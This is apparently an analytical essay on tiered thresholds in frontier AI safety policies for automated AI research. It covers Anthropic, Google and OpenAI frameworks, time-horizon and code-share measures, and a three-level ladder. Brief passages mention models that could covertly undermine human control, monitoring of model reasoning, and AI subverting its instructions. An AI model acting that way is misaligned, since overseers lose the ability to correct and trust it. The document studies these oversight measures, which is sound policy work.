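An AI developer can set several thresholds, as volcano observatories do, and require a light step at the lowest and a demanding one at the highest. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" below the one for automated R&D, which would trigger less demanding versions of the same precautions. It has not added any yet.

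Some of Anthropic's precautions would be easy to scale down. For example, Anthropic promises a full outside review of a risk report only if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the automated R&D threshold. METR reviewed earlier reports anyway, but the policy didn't require Anthropic to allow it. With a lower threshold, the policy could require that review while the risk is still low.

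### Google's Tracked Capability Levels

Google built its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without extra precautions could contribute to severe harm. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that it considers significant but not severe. At a critical level, Google must add a safety case to its risk assessment, which is a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. At a tracked level, the risk assessment is enough, and Google does not recommend a particular security standard.

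A tracked level describes a lesser danger that needs its own precautions, whereas Google's alert thresholds warn that a critical level is near. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, calls using tracked levels good practice and suggests that other companies consider it.

Neither of the two tracked levels covers research automation. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other belongs to the part of the framework on ML R&D and misalignment, but it measures stealth and the model's awareness of its own situation. A model reaches it when Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Google then reassesses the risk periodically and, if necessary, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. A model that made research 1.4 times as fast but had no stealth capabilities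 would not reach this level.

The GovAI review also finds the stealth level vague, because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. The two weapons levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and Google does not define the boundary between them. A lower level gives little extra warning if the company cannot tell it apart from the next one up.

### The gap between OpenAI's two levels

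OpenAI already has two levels for self-improvement, with security controls at High and a halt at Critical, but they are very far apart. In the worked model, High corresponds to a pace multiple of at most 1.2, while the pace test for Critical requires 5. If the pace doubles every six months, going from 1.2 to 5 takes about a year, during which research advances by 33 baseline months. Waiting another six months at a constant pace of 5 to confirm the result brings the total to 63 baseline months.

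OpenAI may have been further along when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in November 2026. If its pace had already doubled, as Anthropic's apparently had, reaching five times the baseline pace would take eight months. In that time OpenAI would make as much progress as in 26 months at the baseline pace, which is still a lot without a new precaution.

OpenAI has other milestones that it could use as thresholds. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI treats these as achievements, and neither triggers precautions. If they also served as thresholds, the company's temptation to announce a goal early would partly offset its temptation to admit late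 that it had crossed a threshold.

### Length of tasks

The best-known candidate for an easier measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a work week and horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

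A threshold of one working day would therefore have been crossed nine months before Anthropic declared that its pace had doubled. But nobody could have been sure at the time, because the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent rate of growth, going from the bottom of that range to the top takes about 13 months. METR had too few long tasks to narrow the range, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer tasks.

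The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a much higher threshold. Developers would halt when an independent body judges that the 50 percent horizon has passed two months. This figure is based on how long a good researcher without AI might need to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. The essay calls the number somewhat arbitrary and puts more weight on having a concrete commitment.

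The hope in the essay was that this would leave about two years to prepare. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, nearly nine times a work week. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach 350 hours about 11 months after GPT-6 Astra, around August 2027. If "two months" counts every hour of the day and night, the date moves to spring 2028, so the proposal needs to specify which definition applies.

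August 2027 is about when AI would take over the research, according to several of the AI Futures Project's methods. The two-month threshold would therefore be a more measurable substitute for OpenAI's Critical level, but it would not give early warning. An early-warning threshold would need to use a much shorter horizon and trigger a milder response than a halt.

The exact horizon is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of growth. But the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so a developer could set its threshold on how fast the horizon grows.

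Growth can also mislead, however. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. A threshold at 1.5 times the historical rate would have been crossed that year, although Anthropic believes that factors other than AI caused the speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models could therefore seem to accelerate just because they are in a range where each doubling is easier.

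Time horizons are also longer on test tasks than on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80 percent success and finds that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own research, and 41 times as long as Google's. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed on 46 percent of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, which suggests a 50 percent horizon of a few hours at most. A company that measures real work gets a more relevant figure, but it can change the result by changing which tasks its staff delegate.

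*How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's estimates for tasks of a few hours rested on few samples, many of them cybersecurity contests, and that the task descriptions were public. A developer could raise its score by training on such contests. If the score were used for a safety threshold, a developer would be tempted to lower it instead, for instance by leaving those contests out of training. METR runs the tests itself, which limits other tricks, but it publishes time horizons only for public models, and the first models to automate research will probably be internal.

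### Code and researcher uplift

The share of code written by AI is easy to count and rises early. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50 percent for new code at Google, and Anthropic's share passed 80 percent by May 2026. A threshold at 50 percent would have given Anthropic at least half a year's warning before it declared the doubling.

The share of code written by AI suits only the lowest threshold, because it cannot exceed 100 percent and AI can write all the code long before the pace of research doubles. It is also easy to manipulate, since a company can decide whether a line that AI drafted and a person edited counts as human-written.

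Researcher uplift is closer to what matters, but harder to measure. Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate of 4 in March 2026, which would have crossed a threshold set at an uplift of 3, but Kwa's estimate of 2.5 in July would not have. A company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could choose the method that gave the lower estimate.

One remedy is to fix the survey question in advance and track how the answers change. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 4 in March and 12 in the autumn. If they overestimated it 2.5-fold both times, the true figure still tripled, from 1.6 to 4.8, which raises the pace in the worked model from 1.1 to 1.6. Chan and colleagues also recommend that companies use such surveys to compare teams, because it matters whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research.

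### Research decisions and choice of experiments

The share of the research that AI leads also rises early. At Anthropic it went from under 1 percent in February 2026 to more than 26 percent in August. If it grew at a steady rate, it passed 5 percent in May or early June, about half a year before the company declared the doubling. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from this trend that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027.

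This is probably the most useful early measure, but "leads" is Anthropic's own category. A company could keep its figure low by having a manager approve every proposal without reading it. An outside reviewer could check how often managers reject or change what AI suggests, but an approval rate near 100 percent might mean either that the proposals are excellent or that managers aren't evaluating them.

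Chan and colleagues suggest checking past work for errors that human reviewers missed. They would be especially concerned if AI made more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also increased. They also propose counting incidents in which AI subverts its instructions, and recording what AI systems have permission to do. A permission list is easy to audit and changes before any damage occurs, but it doesn't show how much AI actually does.

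A threshold could also be set on how much a company learns from each unit of experiment compute when AI chooses the experiments. Better choices ease the compute shortage that might otherwise cap the pace of research. In the worked model, doubling what researchers learn per experiment halves the labour uplift needed to double the pace, from 9 to 4.5.

AI can be good at choosing the better of two research ideas but poor at deciding what to investigate. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A threshold based on this ability would have given a very early warning. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, models also had to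 design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

A model can also do well on old experiments because it read the results during training. To avoid this, a developer could record predictions from the model and from its own researchers before running experiments it had already planned. The test would use almost no extra compute, and sealing the record would make it hard to alter later.

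### Combining the measures

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics because none is reliable alone. Suppose a developer uses three independent measures that each detect a real crossing 80 percent of the time and give a false signal 10 percent of the time.

| Rule | Real crossings detected | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 80% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 99% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 90% | 3% |

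A developer could use "any one" for its lowest level, where a false alarm does little harm, and "two of three" for a more demanding level. Real measures are not fully independent, because most rely on data the company produces, so it would help to include one that outsiders can check. Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties estimate compute use and researcher headcount from public sources, and that governments collect more sensitive figures confidentially.

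### A three-level example

Suppose the danger point is full automation, which comes 18 baseline months after the pace reaches twice the baseline. As in the earlier examples, the pace takes six months to rise from 1.2 to 2 times the baseline and then doubles every six months.

| Level | Measure | Margin in baseline months | Calendar months left | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Prepare | AI leads 5% of the research | 27 | 12 | Build and rehearse the full precautions, but leave the disruptive ones off |
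| 2: Watch | Pace multiple of 1.5 | 24 | 10 | Log and monitor all AI research work, and bring in an outside reviewer |
| 3: Protect | Pace has doubled, or the developer expects it to within six months | 18 | 6 | Switch on the full precautions, and keep new models out of research until they work |

The developer assesses itself monthly, evidence takes two months to appear, and a decision takes one month, so the developer acts four months after crossing a level. The precautions take six months from start to finish, or one month if the developer has already prepared them.

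It crosses level 1 in month 0, starts preparing in month 4 and has the precautions ready to switch on by month 9. It crosses level 3 in month 6 and, even if it waits for evidence instead of using a forecast, decides to switch them on in month 10. They are working in month 11, about a month before full automation. With level 3 alone, it would start building the precautions in month 10 and finish in month 16, about four months after full automation.

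A single threshold at level 1 that triggered all the precautions would be slightly faster, with the precautions working in month 10. The ladder would be better if the acceleration stalled at 1.3, because it would leave the developer with a plan and some tested equipment rather than the full burden of the precautions.

In 2026 Anthropic would have crossed level 1 in May or early June. It would have crossed level 2 by mid-July according to its private figures, or by late September according to its published ones. Under the example's schedule, it would have been a month or two into building its precautions on November 10, when it was in fact still evaluating what crossing its threshold meant. It could have been further ahead, because gathering evidence by counting who leads the research doesn't take two months. Security measures that take years to build would still have to be started before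 level 1.

### Objections to a ladder

More levels give a developer more definitions to argue about and can make a framework needlessly complex, as WHO's six phases were. A developer should keep only the levels that change what people do. If two levels call for the same step, it should merge them, and if nobody can say which test separates them, as with Google's two weapons levels, it should rewrite one. Three levels with different steps seem manageable, but 14 metrics with a threshold each would not be.

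The bottom level will also produce more false alarms. But under the cost-loss rule, preparation that costs 0.1 percent of the harm it would avert is worthwhile even at a 0.2 percent chance of danger. People may still tire of low-level alarms, so a developer should describe level 1 as a reason to prepare, not as an emergency.

The most serious objection to having several thresholds is that crossing them may become routine. If a company passes levels 1 and 2 and nothing bad happens, managers may treat level 3 as a formality. They may also use the small measures they have already taken as a reason to postpone the large one. A single threshold with serious consequences is harder to cross without thinking.

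A developer can reduce this risk by requiring the safeguards at each level to work before it goes further. In the example, it could forbid the use of any new model for research after level 2 until an outside reviewer had confirmed that the monitoring worked. Falling behind on monitoring would then delay the research. But the developer could rewrite its own policy to remove the condition, and a rival's new model would give it a reason to do so. The conditions would be harder to remove if a regulator or an agreement between developers enforced them.
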